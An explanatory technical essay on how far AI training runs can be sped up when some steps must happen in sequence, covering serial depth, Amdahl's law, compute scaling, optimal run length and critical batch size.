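# How far AI training can be accelerated when some steps must happen in sequence

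## What makes a training run take time

Training turns a neural network with random settings into a useful one by repeatedly correcting those settings. The network processes some examples, and a program measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, then adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. The largest models need thousands of chips. Extra chips shorten the run only where they can work at the same time, because some steps cannot start until an earlier step has produced its result. The wall-clock time of a run (the elapsed time, not the summed working time of all the machines) therefore depends on both how much arithmetic there is and how much of it must happen in order.

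### Parameters, batches and updates

A neural network is in effect a very long formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. Large models have billions of them, arranged in layers and stored mostly in tables of numbers called matrices. Each layer multiplies the output of the previous layer by its own matrices and passes the result to the next layer. A language model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

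Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open guide to training on large clusters, divides training into three steps. In the forward pass, examples go through the model's layers to produce outputs, and the program computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong those outputs are. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Finally, an optimizer moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This change is called an update, or gradient step.

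Both passes have a fixed order. On the way up, a layer needs the output of the layer beneath it. On the way down the order comes from the chain rule of calculus, which *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of a 2025 book by researchers at Google DeepMind, works out for a single matrix. Suppose a layer multiplies its input A by its matrix B to give C, and call the loss L. Then

∂L/∂B = Aᵀ (∂L/∂C)  and  ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C) Bᵀ.

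The layer uses ∂L/∂B to correct its parameters, and the layer below needs ∂L/∂A because A was its output. Computing either gradient requires ∂L/∂C, which comes from the layer above. So a 64-layer model, the chapter's example, needs 64 steps up and then 64 steps down for every update, counting each layer as one step.

A gradient from a single example is noisy, so training averages gradients over a batch of examples before each update. The examples in a batch generally do not depend on each other, so different chips can process them at the same time. A transformer, the standard design for language models, can also process all the tokens in a training text at once, because the whole text already exists.

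Updates lack this freedom. Ben-Nun and Hoefler (2018), in *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning*, write the training loop as

w⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = w⁽ᵗ⁾ + u(g, w⁽⁰⁾…w⁽ᵗ⁾, t),

where w⁽ᵗ⁾ stands for the parameters after t updates, g for the gradient at those parameters, and u for the rule that turns a gradient into a change. Since g depends on w⁽ᵗ⁾, update 1,001 has to wait for update 1,000.

The number of updates is the amount of training data divided by the batch size. According to approximate figures from Hugging Face, Meta's Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which works out to about 350,000 updates. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, by the same source's figures, which works out to about 233,000 updates. DeepSeek's run covered ten times as much text with a third fewer updates. Beyond a limit called the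 critical batch size, larger batches save few updates and mostly waste compute.

### Learning from attempts

When a model learns to predict text, the data exist before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data by attempting tasks. Researchers then call the model a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation, or state. For a language model, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the next token as the action and the text so far as the state.

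An episode is one complete attempt at a task. From a starting state, the policy picks an action, the environment (such as a game, a computer terminal or a simulated robot) returns a new state, and this repeats until the attempt ends. A reward is a number that scores the attempt. It can arrive along the way or only at the end, for instance when a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem. A rollout is the process of running the policy to generate an episode, or the resulting record, which many papers call a trajectory.

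The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π as

P(τ | π) = p(s₀) ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where s₀ is the starting state and aₜ is the action at step t. The factor π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's choice, and p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the environment's response to it. Each choice depends on the state that the previous response produced. A chess program cannot choose its fortieth move before it knows where the thirty-ninth and the reply to it have left the board.

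Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, set out how episodes become updates. The current policy makes G attempts at each of B tasks, which gives B × G episodes. A reward function scores them, the trainer turns the scores into an update, and the new parameters go back to the machines that generate episodes. In the plainest arrangement, which engineers call synchronous, each phase waits for the one before it, and the total time is a sum over all updates:

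T = Σ (T_rollout + T_reward + T_update + T_sync).

T_sync is the time it takes to send out the new parameters. With enough machines, all B × G episodes can run in parallel, but T_rollout can never be shorter than the longest episode. Some systems overlap the phases, but this causes staleness, meaning that some episodes come from a policy several updates older than the one being trained.

### Work and serial depth

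Computer scientists represent a computation as a diagram with a dot for each operation and an arrow from each operation to those that need its result. The total work W is the number of dots, and the serial depth D is the number of dots on the longest path along the arrows. If each operation takes one unit of time, a single processor needs time W, and adding processors can cut this to D but no further.

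A computation's depth can be much smaller than its work. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. A program that keeps a running total does them one after another, so its depth is 1,023. A program that adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the 512 results in pairs, and so on, also does 1,023 additions, but its depth is only 10. Matrix multiplication consists largely of such sums, and Ben-Nun and Hoefler find that the depth of one ordinary network layer grows only with the logarithm of its size. Neural networks therefore run well on chips with thousands of arithmetic units.

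Other problems seem impossible to rearrange this way. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may need the same total work. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles, whose blanks a solver can fill independently, but in the hard one each blank depends on the others.

With P processors, the time T_P has to satisfy

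T_P ≥ max(W/P, D),

since P processors perform at most P operations per unit of time, and no number of them can hurry the longest path. There is also a guarantee in the other direction. Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that P processors can always finish within

D + (W − D)/P,

which is slightly less than W/P + D. The proof is short. With unlimited processors the job takes D rounds, and round i contains some number sᵢ of operations. P processors can do that round in sᵢ/P units of time, rounded up to a whole number, which is at most (sᵢ + P − 1)/P. Adding this up over the D rounds gives Brent's bound.

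*Scheduling Theory and Task-Parallel Algorithms I*, an MIT lecture by Leiserson (2022), shows that any scheduler that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready to run will finish within W/P + D, which is at most twice the best possible time. A better ordering of the work can therefore improve on this simple rule by at most a factor of two. Any further speedup has to come from reducing the work, shortening the longest path, or using faster processors.

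Take a job with a million operations and a serial depth of 1,000:

| Processors | Time is at least | Brent's bound: time need be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,990 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

Going from 10 processors to 100 makes the job about nine or ten times faster, but going from 1,000 to 100,000 makes it less than twice as fast. The gains begin to level off near W/D, the average number of operations available at each step of the longest path, which is 1,000 here. Leiserson advises programmers who want nearly the full benefit of each processor to aim for about ten times more parallelism than they have processors, which corresponds to the row with 100 processors in the table.

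Brent's theorem ignores the time processors spend passing data to each other, which matters a good deal on a real cluster. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of scaling as increasing throughput in proportion to the number of chips, and notes that this fails once communication takes longer than computation. Network latency, the delay before a message arrives, also sets a minimum time for each update.

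### Amdahl's law

An older and cruder version of the same limit needs only one number, the share of a job that is serial. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went on managing data, that this part looked sequential, and that special-purpose machines might at best halve it. That overhead alone would cap the gain from parallel hardware at five to seven times. His paper contained no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual formula. If a fraction s of the job is serial and the rest divides perfectly among N processors, then

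speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor and 1% of it, one hour, is serial. With 99 processors, the other 99 hours shrink to one, so the job takes two hours, a speedup of 50. With 1,024 processors, it takes about an hour and six minutes, a speedup of 91. With a million processors, the parallel part takes less than half a second, but the serial hour remains, so no amount of hardware can make the job more than 100 times faster.

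Gustafson disputed how people used the formula. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had three applications with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, for which the formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors. They measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 because they had enlarged the problems to fit the machine. He argued that people with a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem, and that the parallel part grows while the serial part stays about the same.

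This is a fair point about how people use computers, but his speedup compares the machine with a single processor working on the enlarged problem. It doesn't mean that anyone gets the answer to the original problem 1,000 times sooner. His list of things that users enlarge also includes the number of timesteps in a simulation. Timesteps normally have to run in order, so adding more of them makes the serial part longer too.

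### Three chains, and why throughput does not shorten them

Training involves three kinds of sequential dependence. Each layer depends on the layer before it in the forward pass and on the layer after it in the backward pass. Each update depends on the previous one, because its gradient is computed from the parameters that the previous update produced. In reinforcement learning, each step within an episode also depends on the steps before it.

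The chains of sequential steps nest inside one another, so their lengths multiply. Each update to a 64-layer model takes 128 layer-steps, 64 forward and 64 backward, so Llama 1's 350,000 updates on such a model would take about 45 million layer-steps in a row. Reinforcement learning on the same model makes the chain longer. A language model ordinarily generates tokens one at a time, and each token takes a pass through all the layers, so an episode of 10,000 tokens takes 640,000 layer-steps. The update adds another 128. A synchronous run of only 1,000 such updates therefore takes about 640 million layer-steps in a row.

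Throughput is the work all machines together finish per second, and latency is the delay before one particular result is ready. The standard estimate of a run's length uses only throughput. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* sets total compute equal to the hardware's combined throughput multiplied by time, so doubling the throughput halves the time. In the terms above, this estimate is W/P and omits D. It works well as long as there is enough parallel work to keep every chip busy.

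Adding machines can increase throughput without shortening a training run. Suppose 64 machines each run one ten-minute episode per update, and scoring the episodes and updating the model takes another minute. A hundred updates take 1,100 minutes, or 18 hours and 20 minutes. Another 64 machines would double the number of episodes per update to 128, but a hundred updates would take just as long because each must still wait ten minutes for its episodes. The model would learn from 12,800 episodes in that time instead of 6,400. If the larger batches mean that 60 updates are enough, the run ends after 11 hours because it needs fewer updates, though each still takes 11 minutes.

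Suppose the operator had instead replaced the original 64 machines with 64 that generate tokens twice as fast. Throughput during the rollouts also doubles, to 128 episodes in ten minutes. But each episode now takes five minutes, so an update comes every six minutes and the hundred updates take ten hours.

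## How compute and run length grow with model size and data

The total work W needed to train a language model depends almost entirely on its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Engineers count training work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual estimate. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one number and the product joins a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. The backward pass costs about twice that, because each layer computes two gradients, each with a matrix product of the same size. That adds 4 FLOP, so the compute C of a whole run is

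C ≈ 6ND.

In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula leaves out attention, the operation in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to the work, where n is the number of tokens in the text and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). Chinchilla's width is 8,192, so texts of 4,096 tokens would add about 4%. Texts of a million tokens would add ten times the work of all the parameters. DeepSeek's 2026 models accept a million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company began training on texts of about 4,000 tokens, lengthened them in stages, and for most of the run used a form of attention that needs less compute.

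For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Many of the model's layers contain a large set of small sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) points out that 6ND assumes every parameter processes every token, which is true only of dense models. The larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but each token passes through only 49 billion of them. Training it on 33 trillion tokens therefore took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model of the same total size would have needed 33 times as much.

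### How to split a budget between size and data

Since C depends on the product of N and D, the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best split. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the batch size as C^0.24, but the number of updates only as C^0.03. With those exponents, training with a billion times more compute would take fewer than twice as many updates. Chips could share nearly all the extra work, so training would take hardly any longer.

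Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, but each trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and reached a different answer. They estimated the best split in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any of their training curves had reached at each level of compute; they fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the best model size within each; and they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

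L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. Substituting D = C/6N and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best split,

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

from which N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about a half, and all three methods came out near there. Model size and data should grow in step, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

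Chinchilla was trained to test whether a smaller model trained on more text could outperform a larger one for the same compute. It used about as much compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

The fitted formula itself turned out to be wrong, though the rule survived. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and noticed that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, not 20. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit is

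L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

and it implies a ratio of around 20. For Chinchilla, the model-size term comes to 0.082 and the data term to 0.075, close to balance. For Gopher they come to 0.050 and 0.132, so its shortage of data cost far more than its size gained.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had got such a different answer because of the schedule by which the optimizer shrinks its steps during a run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with over 900 training runs and found that the schedule made little difference. In its copy of the 2020 set-up, the best model size grew as roughly C^0.85. Counting the work of the model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase of small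 optimizer steps that had lasted too long for small models, then lowered it to 0.60. Finally, tuning the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size lowered it to about 0.5.

Later checks have barely changed the rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stays near 20 under every interpretation. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the fixed-budget method has a built-in bias. When applied to the data behind Meta's Llama 3, the method recommends too small a model, an error equivalent to 6.5% of that run's compute.

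### Training far past the rule

Few developers now stop at 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper each time someone uses it. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, trained with the same compute at 80 tokens per parameter, would have a loss only 0.005 higher and would cost half as much to run.

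The table below combines DeepSeek's own figures for V4 with data on earlier models, mostly from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The compute column is calculated as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
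| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 16 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,462 | 113 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

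Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025, when recent models stood at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Some of that growth reflects the switch to mixtures of experts. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla rule to dense models, and it is not obvious whether to apply it to the total or active parameters of a mixture of experts. V4-Pro's ratio of data to total parameters matches the rule almost exactly, while V4-Flash's ratio is far above it on either count.

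The number of active parameters affects the length of a training run. At a fixed amount of compute, halving the active parameters doubles the number of tokens and, if the batch size stays the same, the number of updates.

### Compute grows with the square of model size, updates in proportion

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so

C ≈ 6N × 20N = 120N².

A model twice as large needs four times the compute. With batches of B tokens, the number of updates is 20N/B, so at a fixed batch size it only doubles. Hoffmann and colleagues published the optimal compute and data for a range of model sizes. The last column here adds the number of updates for batches of 3 million tokens, the size that Chinchilla used in the second half of its training:

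| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 billion | 6,700 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 205 billion | 68,000 |
| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion | 500,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 21 trillion | 7.1 million |
| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 216 trillion | 72 million |

To double N without lengthening the run, a developer needs four times as many chips and has to finish each update in half the time. If each update took one second, training would take 82 days for the trillion-parameter model in the table and 2.3 years for the ten-trillion-parameter model, regardless of the number of chips.

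Developers have avoided this so far by enlarging the batch as the data grow. DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's batch size during training to a maximum of 94.4 million tokens. If it had used that size throughout, training on 33 trillion tokens would have taken about 350,000 updates. The true number is somewhat higher because the early batches were smaller. Llama 1 also took an estimated 350,000 updates, but it trained on less than a twentieth as much text.

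### One run in days

Suppose someone repeated the V4-Pro run on 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each can perform at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. No real run reaches the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Czech and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in their cost estimate for Llama 3, on an older Nvidia chip; 40% is a slightly more cautious figure. The cluster then delivers

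10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

and the run takes 9.7 × 10²⁴ / 9 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.08 million seconds, or twelve and a half days. At 50% utilisation it takes ten.

With 350,000 updates, each one takes about three seconds. By the same arithmetic, the run would take 30 hours on 100,000 chips, with an update every 0.3 seconds, and three hours on a million chips, with an update every 0.03 seconds. Whether a cluster could finish an update that quickly depends on latency, which this calculation ignores.

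The largest runs need far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 B200s would need 64 days to perform that many operations. (Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate its own episodes, so 6ND does not cover all the compute in such a run.)

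### Why developers do not simply train for longer

A lab can also get more compute by running the same chips for longer. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year across 38 large language models released since 2020. They attribute about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

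They expect this to stop, because of an argument by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Imagine a lab that wants the best possible model by a deadline T and has a fixed sum to spend on chips. It buys them at time S and keeps them until the end. Chips improve at a rate g, so the computing speed that the money buys at time S is H₀e^(gS). By the deadline the lab has accumulated

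F = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S).

A later start means better chips but less time to use them. Differentiating with respect to S gives

dF/dS = H₀e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1],

which is zero when T − S = 1/g. While more than 1/g remains before the deadline, waiting another day gains more from progress than it loses in training time. A lab that starts earlier than that will end up behind a competitor that waited.

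The maximum run length depends on which kinds of progress are counted. Sevilla and colleagues put the improvement in chips per dollar at g = 0.281 a year, which allows runs of up to 3.6 years. Better algorithms also favour a later start, and including their estimate for these cuts the limit to 1.2 years. If the lab's budget is growing too, and it has to buy all its chips at the start, the limit falls to 6.5 months. A lab that can add chips during the run doesn't need to wait for a bigger budget, and an analysis that Epoch added in May 2026 puts its limit at 10.2 months.

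Emberson and Edelman used newer estimates, in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and 1/g is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If frontier runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, they will reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

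The limit is soft. With g at 1.40, a twelve-month run still reaches 94% of the ideal run's effective compute, a three-month run about two thirds, and a two-year run less than half.

If run lengths level off, further growth in compute must come from more or faster chips. Epoch expects either slower growth after 2027 or a faster build-up of clusters. Larger clusters would make the sequential limits matter more, because they would have to fit more work into a run of the same length. The ten-trillion-parameter model above, with its 2.3 years of one-second updates, would far exceed that length unless its developer used larger batches or sped up each update.

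### Whether labs behave this way

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, tested the model against 95 past runs. The chips used were two and a half years old on average and offered about half the computing speed per dollar of the best available, whereas labs that weighed training time against better chips should mostly use new ones. The data also showed no trade-off between the length of a run and the quality of its hardware. New chips arrive every year or two, so a lab that delays by a month usually gains nothing. A lab also keeps its chips after a run ends, which makes a late purchase much less wasteful than the model assumes. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said they did not plan their runs the way the model assumes.

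The longest run in the data, from 2019, lasted six months. That contradicted only the tightest version of the limit, then 5.4 months.

Epoch's reply, now at the top of the critique, concedes that developers mostly weigh the improvement they still see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. But Epoch still regards about a year as a roughly binding upper limit while progress continues at recent rates. The reply also cites newer data showing that run lengths across notable models had grown about 30% a year over a decade, and that large runs such as Llama 3's often took up to 90 days. Extending Emberson and Edelman's faster trend from there would put frontier runs at between six and seven months by the end of 2026.

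The critique seems right that 1/g does not describe how labs choose the length of a run. The limit itself is less affected, because a lab in a hurry to release would choose a shorter run. A more serious problem, which a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* pointed out, is that labs save their models regularly and can resume training with better methods. If most algorithmic improvements could be added partway through a run, labs would have less reason to wait for them, and the limit would move back towards the 3.6 years for hardware alone.

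Renting chips favours shorter training runs. A lab that can rent any number of chips for any length of time should, on Epoch's reasoning, wait until just before the deadline and then train very briefly on an enormous cluster. According to the critique, this would fail in practice because training does not parallelise without limit.

### Retraining when progress is fast

Faster progress makes the best training run shorter. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses that algorithms improve fourfold a year. With the same hardware trend, these rates limit the best run to about nine and seven months, respectively. Older recipes can fall behind quickly. For example, DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*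 (2026) that this model, with 8 or 16 billion active parameters, performs about as well as the earlier V4-Pro, which has 49 billion.

If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, 1/g would be about six weeks. Forecasters take such rates seriously because AI systems might take over AI research and improve the software, making themselves better researchers in a feedback loop that needs no extra hardware. One objection is that each new generation must first be trained, which takes months. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note, examines this objection.

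Its first argument starts from Forethought's highly uncertain estimate that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training time has to halve as well. The lab can halve it by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a more capable model with the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, which is a much larger delay proportionally.

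Forethought also built a spreadsheet model in which AI research becomes fully automated while training still takes 100 days, and algorithms initially double in efficiency about every month. The table shows how many months pass before the modelled software efficiency grows without bound, a point that real software would not reach:

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
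|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the time in the spreadsheet but adds a fifth in the simple count. In the simple count, labs shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, while the spreadsheet starts with both fast progress and long runs. Forethought concludes that retraining would not stop an acceleration, but that the whole process would be unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs had already become much shorter.

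In the spreadsheet, each day of training adds to what the model has already accumulated, so no generation really starts from zero, which shortens the delay. Two other assumptions lengthen it: half the compute goes to retraining instead of research, and the spreadsheet leaves out improvements that don't require retraining from scratch, such as better use of tools.

The claim that matters most for wall-clock time is that halving the compute halves the training time. Forethought says that this holds only if training parallelises well enough, and that retraining could otherwise cause a much longer delay. If a better algorithm learns the same amount from half as many updates, the run takes half as long. If the saving comes from a smaller model that needs just as many updates, the run takes half as long only if each update does. In the B200 example, three halvings of the second kind would shorten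 V4-Pro's run from twelve and a half days to about a day and a half, but only if the cluster could complete an update every 0.4 seconds instead of every three.

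## How far larger batches can replace successive updates

Doubling the batch size halves the number of successive updates, provided the model still learns as much from each token. It does so up to a point, because a larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which allows a larger step. Once the gradient is accurate, extra examples barely change it, so enlarging the batch further barely reduces the number of updates needed.

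### The gradient noise scale

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) works out where that point lies. Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all possible training examples. A batch of B examples gives an estimate, G_est, with mean G and covariance Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples.

The optimizer changes the parameters θ by −εG_est, where ε is the step size, or learning rate. For a small change, the new loss is approximately

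L(θ − εG_est) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀG_est + ½ε² G_estᵀ H G_est.

H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss and describes how its surface curves. The middle term is the gain from moving downhill, and the last term is the cost of overshooting on a curved surface. Averaged over all the batches that the program might have drawn, the new loss is

L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε² [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B],

where tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The noise does not affect the average gain, because its errors cancel out, but it adds tr(HΣ)/B to the cost. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best step size,

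ε_best = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B),

with ε_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) and B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG). Putting this step back into the formula gives the expected improvement from one update:

gain = gain_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where gain_max = |G|⁴/(2GᵀHG).

When the batch size is one tenth of the gradient noise scale (B_noise), an update achieves 9% of the maximum gain, and doubling the batch raises this to 17%. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half the maximum gain. A batch ten times the noise scale achieves 91%, so even an infinite batch could add only the remaining 9%.

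Computing H is too expensive for a large model. If the surface curved equally in all directions, H would cancel out and leave

B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²,

the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. This costs almost nothing to measure during training. Each chip already computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and comparing the length of these gradients with the length of their average reveals how much of them is noise.

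### Trading updates against data

Suppose the noise scale stayed constant throughout a run, and perfect gradients would need S_min updates. With batches of B examples, each update achieves only part of the maximum gain, so the run needs

S = S_min (1 + B_noise/B)

updates. The number of examples it processes is

E = BS = E_min (1 + B/B_noise),

where E_min = B_noise × S_min. Combining the two formulas gives

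(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

In practice the noise scale changes during training, but when McCandlish and colleagues fitted S_min and E_min to the results of real runs, the runs followed this curve closely. They define the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min.

| Batch size, relative to B_crit | Updates, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
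| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Tripling the batch from the critical size removes a third of the updates but doubles the data and compute. Increasing it further, to ten times the critical size, removes only about a sixth of the remaining updates and nearly triples the data. No batch size brings the number of updates below S_min.

### From ImageNet to Dota 2

McCandlish and colleagues measured critical batch sizes by training models at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Averaged over a run, the critical size was about 15,000 images for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 100,000 tokens for a small language model, and 3 million frames for the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. The same measurement was impractical for the full five-a-side game, so they estimated a critical size of at least 8 million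 frames.

The simple noise scale predicted these sizes to within about a factor of ten. It was 30,000 for ImageNet, twice the measured value, and 300,000 for one-against-one Dota, a tenth of the measured value. The critical size also grew during training, from 1,000 images at the start of the ImageNet run. Early in training, most examples need the same crude corrections. Later, the gradient they share shrinks while the differences between their gradients remain, so each update has to average over more examples.

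In 2017, Goyal and colleagues trained an ImageNet model in one hour using batches of about 8,000 images. They increased the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which matches the formula for ε_best when B is far below B_noise. By 2018, other groups had reached batches of 64,000 images with optimizers that adjust the learning rate for each layer. That was four times the critical batch size that McCandlish and colleagues measured without this technique, an early sign that the limit depends on the optimizer as well as the task.

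The Dota results suggested that harder tasks might not need many more successive updates. The noise scale for Dota was about a thousand times that for Atari games, but the number of updates needed to train an agent was not much larger. McCandlish and colleagues suggested that much of the extra compute for more powerful models might therefore be run in parallel.

### In language models, the limit follows the data

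Larger language models usually train on more text, so a rise in critical batch size could come from either the model's size or the amount of text. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues separated the two effects using models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They chose a target loss for each model and counted the updates needed to reach it at different batch sizes. To avoid fixing the length of each run in advance, they kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters.

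Their critical batch size is the size at which a run needs 20% more data than an efficient small-batch run. On the 2018 curve, that size is roughly a fifth of B_crit, so values from the two definitions are not directly comparable.

When model size N and data D grew together, the critical batch size grew as N^0.47. When the amount of data stayed fixed, it grew only as N^0.087, so a model 14 times larger could use a batch only about 26% larger. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues report that the critical batch size grew as about D^0.47 when the model stayed fixed and the data grew. The weak effect of model size is supported by a theoretical result that training becomes effectively independent of width in very wide networks.

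In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) used a different method and also found that critical batch size scaled with the amount of training data, not the number of parameters. They let the learning rate fall to zero, as developers commonly do, and fitted a curve of loss against data for each batch size. They then used the curves to estimate how much data each batch size would need to reach a given loss.

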